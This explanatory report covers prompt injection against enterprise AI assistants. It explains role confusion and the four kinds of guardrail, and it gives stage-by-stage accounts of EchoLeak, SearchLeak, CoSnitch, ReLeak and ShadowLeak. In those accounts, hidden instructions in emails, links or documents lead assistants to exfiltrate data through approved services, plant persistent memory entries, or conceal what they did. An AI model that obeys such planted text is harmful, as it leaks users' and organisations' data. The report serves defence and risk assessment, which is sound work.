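# Prompt injection in enterprise AI assistants: how common it is and how organisations detect and respond to it

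## What is prompt injection, and what guardrails does it get past?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. An attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those given by the organisation that runs the software or the person using it. The attacker may type this text into a chat window, or leave it in an email, document or web page that the model will later read. The damage depends on what the software can do, and can range from a misleading summary to a confidential file sent to a stranger.

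### How an enterprise assistant reads

The usual target inside an organisation is an enterprise assistant, a product that the organisation gives its staff or customers and that often has access to mail, files or business systems. The assistant runs on a language model, which is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), one at a time. The operator, the organisation that runs the assistant, steers the model with a system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that comes before every conversation and covers matters such as tone, permitted topics and what to keep confidential. A system prompt can be as short as one sentence. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes an early Twitter bot that was simply instructed to answer tweets about remote work with positive comments.

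Most enterprise assistants also draw on company documents. When an employee asks about parental leave, search software finds the relevant passages in the company's files and adds them to the question before it goes to the model. Many assistants also have tools, which are functions the model can call to send email, look up a customer or run code. An assistant that acts through tools is called an agent.

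On the screen all of this looks orderly, with the employee's question in one box and the answer in another. The model receives it joined end to end:

```
system prompt + employee's question + retrieved documents + tool results
      → one continuous text → language model → next token
```

Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text it is given to go on. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that if someone deletes a turn from that text, the model has no record of it.

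Model providers' software inserts role tags into the text to mark whether each stretch comes from the operator, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Users cannot type a genuine tag, because the software breaks any imitation into ordinary characters. Providers then train the model to rank the operator's system prompt above the user, and to use tool output as information but never obey it. If models tracked the tags reliably, they would treat a command on a web page as tool output and not follow it.

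Ye and colleagues tested whether models use role tags to identify the source of text. They took neutral snippets of web text, wrapped each one in each of five role tags, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the words were identical in every copy, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights are public. With correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, which labelled every word as the user's. The model was inferring the source of the text from its style, even when the tags contradicted it.

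The same measure predicts which attacks work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% when the model was least confused about the source of the text to 70% when it was most confused. They measured this confusion before the model began to answer. This probing needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot show directly what happens inside closed commercial models, but the researchers' attacks on those models also worked when the text imitated a trusted source.

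*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion more abstractly, with a formal proof that models which represent instructions and data with the same set of tokens cannot fully separate the two. As empirical support, the paper compares a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user turns from UltraChat-200K, a dataset of artificial conversations in which a ChatGPT model played the user. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the system prompts' vocabulary also appears in the user turns, depending on how the text is split into tokens. This overlap is less striking than it may look, since people also use the same words to give orders and to report facts and can mostly tell which is which, but it does rule out the easy remedy of identifying instructions by their vocabulary.

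Some researchers are trying to build the missing marker into the model. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes two small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, that received the system prompt, the user's input and the assistant's reply in separate streams. Direct and indirect attacks generally succeeded less often against these models than against versions trained on one joined stream, and neither version was trained on examples of attacks. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training a model to carry out an instruction only when an explicit call names the labelled block that contains it. The model still has to learn to respect those labels, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies as the hard part because a label offers no protection unless it changes what the model does.

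### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program may paste a visitor's input straight into a half-written command. A visitor who types SQL where the program expects a name can then change the command to read or delete the whole database. In September 2022 Riley Goodside publicised examples of a similar attack on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which followed instructions contained in text it was supposed to translate. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name prompt injection, because here too a program was combining trusted and untrusted text. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, adds that the company Preamble had probably found the flaw earlier without publicising it.

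Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder and the user's text separately, and the database treats that text as a value whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for an equivalent for language models, with separate slots for instructions and data. One OpenAI model already had two such slots, but attacks through the data slot still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the design of language models at the time.

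The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since warned security staff against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025), David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that people who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix and design their systems accordingly. A database engine distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training the model to favour the real instructions and marking the data are all attempts to impose one.

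David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them, as when a junior clerk gets the director's assistant to sign a form. Engineers can normally repair a confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". The operator can therefore only make attacks less likely and less harmful, and should not use a model where the remaining risk is too great. David C sees a good chance that there will never be a cure, but does not rule one out. Work on separate streams and typed blocks may still succeed, though none of it has yet produced a boundary as firm as the parameterised query. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after a decade in which developers added databases to websites faster than they protected them. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if organisations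 put generative AI into most of their applications without designing for injection.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the person using the assistant types the attack. For example, a customer might attack a shop by sending its chatbot a message that makes it ignore the shop's refund rules.

In an indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in something the assistant will read, without interacting with the assistant directly. An innocent user then triggers them by asking for a summary or a search. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4. They observed that people had previously assumed the user did the prompting. They listed web pages, code repositories, emails and images as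 possible carriers, and compared letting such a system read untrusted text to running untrusted code. They also described a case that doesn't fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection, in which the victim enters the attack by copying text from an attacker's website into the chat without noticing the instruction it contains.

Indirect injection matters more to an organisation whose assistant has wide access, because the attacker misuses the access already granted to the assistant and needs none of their own. FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, stresses that no computer intrusion takes place.

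A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid, such as instructions for making a drug. Willison complained in 2024 that people kept confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection. According to maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application combines trusted and untrusted text. By that test, coaxing a drug recipe out of a model with no application around it is only a jailbreak. The customer with the refund used prompt injection but did not jailbreak the model, since no safety rule forbids refunds. An attack is both when typed text overrides the system prompt to obtain forbidden material. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as distinct techniques, either of which can enable the other.

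Some definitions of prompt injection include jailbreaking. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers. An older version of *LLM01*, its entry on prompt injection, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, and SC Media reports that OWASP regards jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The choice of definition affects any count of attacks. An organisation that follows OWASP will count an employee's attempt to make the chatbot swear as prompt injection, while one that follows Willison will not.

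### Four kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is any measure meant to keep an assistant within its rules. Organisations have four kinds, and prompt injection gets past each in a different way.

A model's provider trains it to resist prompt injection by showing it many attacks and rewarding it for ignoring them. This stops many attacks. Ye and colleagues tested six models from 2025 by hiding ordinary injections in a web page. Five obeyed in 0–2% of attempts, and the sixth in 26%. When the injected text imitated a more trusted source, all six obeyed in 56–70% of attempts. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly memorised what known attacks look like and had not learned to recognise where text comes from. Providers have since trained their leading models to mostly resist this particular attack, but a model that relies on memorised attacks remains vulnerable to new variations.

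The system prompt is easy to change. An operator can use it to tell the model that retrieved documents are only material to read, and can wrap those documents in visible markers. David C cites Microsoft research which found that such marking makes injection harder. But the warning is part of the same stream of text as the attacker's instructions, which can counteract it. In one 2022 prompt, Goodside warned the model that the passage might contain trickery and told it to carry on translating regardless, but it still followed the injected instructions. Today's models are far better at following such warnings, but there is still no guarantee that they will. The system prompt is also not a safe place for passwords or confidential rules. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's current advice to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the model's hidden context.

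Filters are separate programs that inspect the model's input or output. They can catch known attack phrases in the input and recognisable secrets, such as card numbers, in the output. A list of banned phrases is weak protection because attackers can endlessly reword a request or put instructions in images or encoded text. Many filters therefore use a second language model to check the text. That model also processes the attacker's text, and Willison's 2022 post already included an example in which the injected text addressed the second model directly and got it to report that nothing was wrong.

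Limits on actions work differently, because ordinary software enforces them outside the model. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail to outside addresses, no wording will make it send any. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. Such limits do not prevent the model from being fooled, and they do not stop an attack that aims only to produce a false summary or bad advice. They also make the assistant less useful to the organisation.

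Human approval is another of these limits, as long as it also happens outside the conversation. Ye and colleagues note that models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real one. An approval that exists only as a line in the chat can therefore be forged, sometimes by the model itself.

### How security organisations rate the risk

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that supports state and local governments, judges prompt injection "likely an increasing threat" to them in its March 2026 report, *Prompt Injections*. Their exposure has grown as more employees use generative AI. In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82% said that employees used it in their daily work, up from 53% a year before (Help Net Security, *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*). Like the NCSC, CIS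 attributes the weakness to models that do not separate instructions from other data, and it holds that training alone is not enough protection. CIS (2026) advises organisations to give AI tools the least access they need, require human approval before a tool runs code or deletes data, keep an inventory of what each tool can reach, and include AI in penetration tests.

CIS bases its forecast on wide adoption, known susceptibility and published accounts of attackers' intentions, not on a count of attacks on governments. The announcement describes real-world examples in which attackers stole data, while Help Net Security introduces the report's cases as proof-of-concept scenarios. At least one of those cases, however, involved a tampered update to a released coding assistant.

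The 2026 edition of the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which OWASP (2026) released in August, ranks prompt injection first, as earlier editions did. Disclosure of sensitive information comes second, and third is "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. For the first time, OWASP also checked its experts' opinions against incident records. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the incidents 25% of the weight and the experts' vote 75%.

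Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's top ten, but it would not have made the list on incident data alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP argues that security teams fight injection hard, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database and the count understates the risk. That may well be right, but the count cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if successful attacks were rare, if victims kept quiet, or if people logged incidents under the leaked data rather than the injection that caused the leak. The first-place ranking is therefore an expert judgement about how exposed these systems are, and is weak evidence of how often they are attacked.

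## How does an attack on a company's assistant unfold?

An indirect injection has to pass through five stages before an organisation loses any data. First, the attacker's text arrives somewhere the assistant can read it. Second, the assistant retrieves that text while handling an ordinary request. Third, the model treats the text as an instruction. Fourth, it follows the instruction by accessing private data or calling a tool. Fifth, the result leaves the organisation. Different guardrails cover different stages, and any one of them can stop the theft if it works.

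More ambitious attacks add further stages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists seven in all, following the "kill chain" that defenders use to describe conventional intrusions. Besides getting in, overcoming the model's safety rules and doing the damage, an attack may explore what the assistant can reach, plant instructions that survive into later sessions, take new orders from the attacker, or spread to other systems and users. Attackers can skip or merge any of these. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that attacks had grown from three stages to five over three years. They picked prominent cases, including research demonstrations, so the review shows what has become possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

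### EchoLeak, from the inbox to the attacker

EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, is a well-documented example. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office applications. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' own account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each step of the attack to the defence that failed. The attacker needed only an employee's email address, without an account or malware.

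The email first went through spam and malware filters, which had little to detect because it contained only text. It then reached a classifier that Microsoft had built to screen material for injected instructions before the model receives it. The classifier passed the email because it read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. A classifier needs a great many examples to cover all the topics, tones and languages an attacker might use, and good collections of real injections are scarce.

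The attack could begin only when an employee's question led Copilot to retrieve the email, so Aim's researchers wrote it to match questions on many workplace subjects. Copilot mixed mail from strangers with internal documents in the same text, and a limit on retrieval that kept them apart could have stopped the attack at this point. Reddy and Gujral class the mixing as a failure of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. They report that Microsoft's patches introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. Restricting outside mail also removes material that employees need, for example when they ask for a summary of this week's messages from suppliers.

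Once the email was in the model's input, only the model's training and the system prompt could have stopped it from following the email's instructions, and both failed. Safety training may not even apply to such an attack. Brodt and colleagues note that an injection needs no jailbreak if it asks only for things the model would do for an honest user. Copilot routinely finds information and puts links into its answers.

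Copilot's permission system correctly limited the assistant to what the signed-in employee was entitled to read. But the attacker's instructions ran with that employee's access, which is the confused deputy problem that the NCSC describes. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model draw on data from inside it without the user's consent. Anything in the model's input could leak, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, Teams chats or shared files. It would have helped to lower the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it was processing, as David C recommends.

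Copilot could not send email on its own, so the researchers needed another way to get the data out. The injected instructions told the model to put the data inside a web address in its answer. Microsoft's output filter removed outside links, but missed some less common ways of writing them. A link still needs a click, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser could load images only from a list of approved sites, which did not include the attacker's server. However, the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own infrastructure. The employee might have noticed what looked like a broken image. Copilot's answer did not mention the email because the email contained an instruction not to.

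EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, so the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. However, data could leak only if the employee asked Copilot a question. Apart from not using Copilot, customers could do little to protect themselves. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the Copilot flaw. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, the company tried a first fix in April 2025 but found further problems related to the flaw in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said five months was very long for a flaw of this kind, and attributed the delay partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft applied the final fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

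### The Copilot flaws disclosed in 2026

If novelty was the main cause of the delay, later repairs should have been faster. Four further disclosures in 2026 give some idea of whether they were.

*SearchLeak*, which the security company Varonis published in June 2026, describes an attack that starts when an employee opens a link to Copilot Enterprise Search. The link contains a search query, which Copilot carries out as an instruction. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, tools that judge links by the reputation of the site would have let it through. The attack could expose emails, including login codes and password-reset links, as well as meeting details and company files. Microsoft had a guardrail that made the answer harmless, but it acted only once the answer was complete, after the browser had started to display it and send out the data. The data left through Bing, another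 approved Microsoft service, which fetches outside addresses.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's official record of SearchLeak, listed the flaw as fully mitigated on 4 June. Neither that record nor Varonis says when Microsoft learned of the flaw, so the repair time is unknown. Varonis found an earlier one-click flaw, Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot. It reported that flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

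The attack in the July case altered documents rather than stealing data. In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), the blogger Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in one document could make Copilot in Word alter another document and copy the instructions into it. In his example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised, and gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Copilot changes figures in the report and hides the instructions there too. A colleague who later uses that report as a source spreads the attack to a third document, even if the original no longer exists. The victim doesn't click a malicious link, but someone has to choose the infected document as a source.

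Måløy reported this to Microsoft on 6 March. A new editing feature in April blocked Måløy's original wording, but the attack worked again within days using a different task. On 14 July Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack, including the self-copying, on the still newer GPT-5.6. Måløy published on 28 July, 144 days after the report and after two extensions of the agreed deadline. The attack still worked, and Måløy did not release the prompts. The first repair blocked a known attack but left close variations open, as one would expect from Ye and colleagues' experiments.

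CoSnitch, another one-click attack from Varonis, followed in August. It affected Copilot Personal, which an article from United Nations University stresses is the consumer product. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) still treats it as a risk to companies, because employees connect outside accounts to the assistant. The flaw could expose the contents of a linked Gmail account, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive, and in one test Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The researchers found a way in by asking Copilot why a link could not start a prompt automatically. Its explanations mentioned an undocumented setting that still worked.

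CoSnitch also included an indirect route. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, hidden text on the page could write an instruction into the assistant's long-term memory. The instruction would then influence every later conversation until the user deleted it, even if they changed their password. This is the persistence stage that Brodt and colleagues describe. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fix about eight months later, on 18 August 2026.

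In December the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs and part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click chains, which Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak one year on. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) explains that each chain begins with an email the victim need not open and takes effect when the victim makes a legitimate request that leads Copilot to search the mailbox. The chains differ in how confidential email data gets out. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), one uses an image address, one a link to a saved file, and one code that should have had no outside connection. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) adds that the image route again ran through Bing.

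Microsoft patched the three chains on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. AIAIAI.FYI does not say when Cato reported them, so these dates do not show how long the repairs took.

| Flaw and date of disclosure | Found by | What an attacker could do | What the victim had to do | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Aim Security | Take data from mail, files and chats | Use Copilot as usual | About 5 months |
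| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Varonis | Take emails, login codes, meeting details and files | Click a link | Unknown |
| Instructions in Word, July 2026 | Håkon Måløy | Alter documents and spread to new ones | Give Copilot an infected document | Not fixed after 144 days |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Varonis | Take data from connected accounts; change the assistant's memory | Click a link; for the memory attack, ask for a summary of a web page | About 8 months |
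| ReLeak, December 2026 | Cato AI Labs | Take confidential data from emails | Use Copilot as usual | Unknown |

Other Copilot flaws also became public in 2026. For example, Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes flaws that its author reported to Microsoft in 2025, which allowed data theft and lasting changes to the assistant's memory. Microsoft has patched those too.

The known repair times do not suggest that Microsoft has become faster, though three cases involving different products are too few to establish a trend. The cases do show that Microsoft can block the route an attack uses to send data out. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak chains all used an approved Microsoft service, and a company can close that kind of route with ordinary software. The Word attack needs no such route because the damage stays inside the document. The only thing left to correct is the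 model's tendency to follow instructions in its source material, which two attempts failed to do.

Faisal (2026) quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Cato and Varonis both sell protection for AI systems, so they benefit from alarm about attacks. But Microsoft patched every flaw they reported, so the evidence that the flaws existed doesn't come only from the two companies.

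### The same stages in other vendors' assistants

Copilot dominates this list partly because it is widely used and researchers keep returning to it, but the underlying weakness also affects assistants from companies other than Microsoft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. The attack worked when the user had connected the agent to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address containing what it had found.

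The first four stages match EchoLeak, but the data leaves by a different route. In EchoLeak the employee's own browser made a request, which the company could in principle see. Deep Research made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers. A company that relies on watching its own network would need the vendor's records to detect it. The researchers succeeded in every repeated test, which shows that the flaw was dependable. That result doesn't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, because the researchers had already refined the attack and controlled the set-up.

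Varonis found a similar problem in the assistant made by Atlassian, which sells software for managing projects and company documents. The flaw, which Varonis named RovoBlast, could leak data after one click. The assistant can have access to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and the messaging service Slack as well as Atlassian's own products, so a single flaw may expose several of these systems at once.

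### Demonstrated flaws and criminal attacks

None of the flaws described so far has a known victim. Researchers built and tested each attack, and they reported the Copilot ones to Microsoft. News coverage often gives a different impression. The full headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to a "new ReLeak campaign", although "campaign" normally means a series of attacks by criminals or spies. Okemwa's *A "critical" Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility* (2026), on SearchLeak, also carried the title "Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing", but the attackers were Varonis's researchers. Academic writing can also mislead. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use, and their timeline records no attacks on customers.

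The first-hand statements are more careful. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had not affected its customers, and heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that the company lists the flaw as never exploited. Ravia also knew of no affected customers. Microsoft's record for SearchLeak lists exploitation as "No", and The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) states that Varonis presented a proof of concept. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch. En Klype Salt describes Måløy's own tests with prompts that Microsoft had received in advance.

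For ReLeak, it is less clear who said that no customers were affected. The line under Faisal's headline attributes this to Microsoft, but the article itself attributes it to Cato, which said only that it knew of none.

That difference in wording matters because these attacks leave little evidence. The outgoing request in CoSnitch looked like Copilot fetching any other web page, and according to Varonis, the change to the assistant's memory produced no log entry that security software would flag. An outside researcher who has seen no evidence of abuse may have had no way to see it. Microsoft runs the service and is much better placed to check, but it also has a reason to reassure its customers, and it did not explain what it examined in either its statement on EchoLeak or its record for SearchLeak. Criminals probably still did not use these flaws on a large scale, since large thefts tend to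 surface eventually through extortion or the sale of the data, but a few unnoticed thefts are harder to rule out.

Severity scores also do not show whether anyone has used a flaw in a real attack. They rate how easily an attacker could use it and how much harm would follow. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. CoSnitch received 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "critical" but scored it only 6.5, because the required click lowered the score. Counting entries in a vulnerability database likewise gives the number of flaws discovered, not the number of break-ins.

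### Direct attacks on customer-facing chatbots

Attackers can target a shop's or a bank's public chatbot directly, without planting instructions and waiting for the assistant to read them. Brodt and colleagues point out that direct attacks need no special privileges, because anyone who can use the chatbot can try. The attacker sees every reply and can keep rewording the request until one version works. Reddy and Gujral cite earlier work that distinguishes two aims: making the model do a different task from the one its operator set, and making it reveal its hidden instructions.

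The harm an attack can do depends on what the operator has connected to the assistant. A chatbot that answers questions from a public help page can embarrass the company or reveal its system prompt. One that can issue refunds or change account details can cost customers money, so the important guardrail is a limit on its actions. The refund system should check the order, and the account system should check the person's identity, regardless of the chatbot's output.

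Meta's AI support assistant seems to have lacked such a check. In June 2026 malicious actors tricked it into giving them access to some of Instagram's largest accounts, according to Creative Collaboration's *This Copilot vulnerability could expose emails, 2FA codes, and other sensitive data* (2026). Unlike the Copilot flaws, this was a real attack with victims. The brief report does not explain how the attackers did it. They may have injected instructions, or they may just have lied about who they were, as people have long done to human support staff.

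## How many organisations say they have been attacked?

Few attacks on enterprise assistants have become public with a known victim, but organisations have little reason to announce attacks they stopped or quietly dealt with. Surveys can include some of these cases. In the three that come closest to asking about prompt injection, 32%, 21% and 14% of respondents reported it or something similar at their own organisation, but each figure also includes other kinds of attack. Surveys about AI incidents in general give figures from 15% to 88%, and much of what they count is unrelated to prompt injection.

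An attack is an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An incident is an event that the organisation treats as a problem, even if it did no lasting harm. A breach means that someone gained access to data or systems without permission. The companies that publish these surveys often use the three words interchangeably, and their headlines tend to use the most alarming one.

### Attacks through the prompt

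The 32% comes from Gartner, a firm that sells technology research and advice. Between March and May 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. About 97 of them said their organisation had experienced a prompt-based attack on AI applications in the previous 12 months. If the 302 were a random sample of such leaders, the true share would probably lie between 27% and 37%. In the same survey, 29% reported an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications. The two groups may overlap, so the percentages should not be added together.

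Gartner's announcement describes the category but doesn't give the wording of the survey question. Its example is an attacker who writes prompts that manipulate a model into biased or malicious output. That would cover a customer who jailbreaks a shop's chatbot for fun, and the description doesn't require the attempt to have worked. The example is also closer to direct injection than to instructions hidden in an email. The survey ended in May 2025, a month before EchoLeak became public, so few respondents can have had a zero-click attack on an office assistant in mind. In the same survey, 62% reported an attack with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a person's voice or face). Gartner analyst Akif Khan called deepfakes and AI-assisted phishing mainstream, and described attacks through the prompt as "emerging and gaining traction".

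A year later, Gartner (2026) named prompt injection one of four critical threats, along with deepfakes, the compromise of AI applications and attacks on software supply chains. Gartner sorted threats by how much good information exists about them and whether attackers have the advantage over defenders, so a critical threat can still be uncommon. The ranking does not update the 32% figure, because Gartner did not report what share of organisations had been attacked.

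The lowest of the three figures, 14%, comes from a survey by Georgian, an investor in software companies, and the research firm NewtonX. In March and April 2026 they surveyed 252 technical decision makers at companies that sell software to other businesses. Georgian's *The Governance Gap* (2026) prints the question beside the results: "Which AI-related incidents has your organization experienced in the past 12 months?" About 35 respondents (14%) chose "prompt injection or jailbreak". Hallucinations (false statements generated by a model) that had caused a business error were chosen by 40%, policy or compliance violations by 21%, and data leakage or unintended exposure by 17%.

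Because Georgian asked about incidents, many respondents probably left out failed attempts, which may partly explain why the figure is less than half of Gartner's. The categories also overlap, and some injections may appear only as the leaks they caused, as with OWASP's incident count. 55% of respondents reported at least one kind of incident. The four shares add up to 92%, so those respondents chose between one and two kinds each on average.

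Georgian also asked respondents which threat to AI agents worried them most. Prompt injection was the top concern for 28%, twice the share that had experienced an injection or a jailbreak. Only excessive agency ranked higher, at 32%. Like OWASP's ranking, these answers do not show how many organisations have been attacked.

The 32% and 14% figures both come close to measuring prompt injection as OWASP broadly defines it, but both include an unknown number of jailbreaks, which Willison's narrower definition excludes.

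### Manipulation, poisoning and exposed data

The most recent of the three results is from a survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. BCG's *Attackers Have Found a New Target* (2026), released on 8 December, says that cyberattacks now target organisations' own AI systems. According to EconoTimes' *BCG Survey Flags Attacks on AI Systems as Defensive Programs Remain Limited* (2026), 21% of the 1,000 senior leaders surveyed had encountered manipulation of their AI systems, including prompt injection or poisoning.

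Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. It takes place before or during training, whereas prompt injection works on a finished model. The 21% is therefore an upper limit on the share of BCG's respondents who knowingly encountered injection, and the true share could be far lower if most of that 21% were thinking of poisoning.

Another survey makes the combined figure hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that the compliance company IO polled 3,000 IT security leaders in the UK and the US, and 26% said their organisation had suffered a data poisoning attack. That is higher than BCG's figure for poisoning and injection combined. It is also surprisingly high for an attack on training data, since Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) found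 that most adopters used models hosted by a vendor and few ran or adapted their own. Some of IO's respondents may have counted tampered documents that an assistant looks up while answering, which can also carry an indirect injection. If so, the boundary between the two attacks is unclear to respondents as well as in BCG's category.

BCG's respondents reported data exposure more often than manipulation, with sensitive data exposed through their own AI tools or data pipelines at 32% of organisations, according to EconoTimes. An employee can cause such exposure without any attacker, for example by pasting a confidential contract into a chatbot. EconoTimes also cites telemetry from the security company Check Point, which in July 2026 rated one in 36 prompts from companies as carrying a high risk of leaking sensitive data. Among organisations that regularly used generative AI tools, 88% had at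 least one such prompt that month. These prompts were not confirmed leaks, but they show how easily data could get out without any injection.

BCG has also published much higher figures for AI-enabled attacks, in which criminals use AI as a tool, for instance to write convincing phishing emails. The victim need not use AI at all. In December 2025, BCG (2025) reported that 60% of companies in a survey of 500 senior leaders believed they had experienced such an attack in the past year. In August 2026, 89% of about 300 cybersecurity leaders reported AI-enabled attacks, according to EconoTimes. The 60%, the 89% and the new 21% don't form a trend.

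### AI incidents of any kind

Several security vendors have surveyed organisations about "AI incidents", a broad category that can include prompt injection among many other kinds of incident. Their results range widely.

Lakera, which sells software that protects AI systems, collected 183 valid survey responses between June and August 2025. Of the respondents, 15%, or about 27 people, reported a security incident related to generative AI in the past year. Lakera names prompt injection, data leakage and biased outputs as the most common kinds. It found respondents through its professional network, industry mailing lists and invitations to people who had played Gandalf, its online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. These players know more about prompt injection than most people, which should make them better at recognising an attack and perhaps also at preventing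 one. Lakera warns that the sample is not representative and may lean towards early adopters and people who care about security.

In Lakera's 2024 survey, the share was about 9%. The six-point rise to 15% is only weak evidence of a trend, because the later figure alone has a margin of error of about five points, and Lakera advises readers to treat small differences as showing only a direction. The 15% may also understate the risk to organisations that run these systems, because only 45% of respondents' organisations were already implementing generative AI, while 35% were exploring it and 20% were planning to. If every incident happened at an organisation in the implementing group, a third of that group had one.

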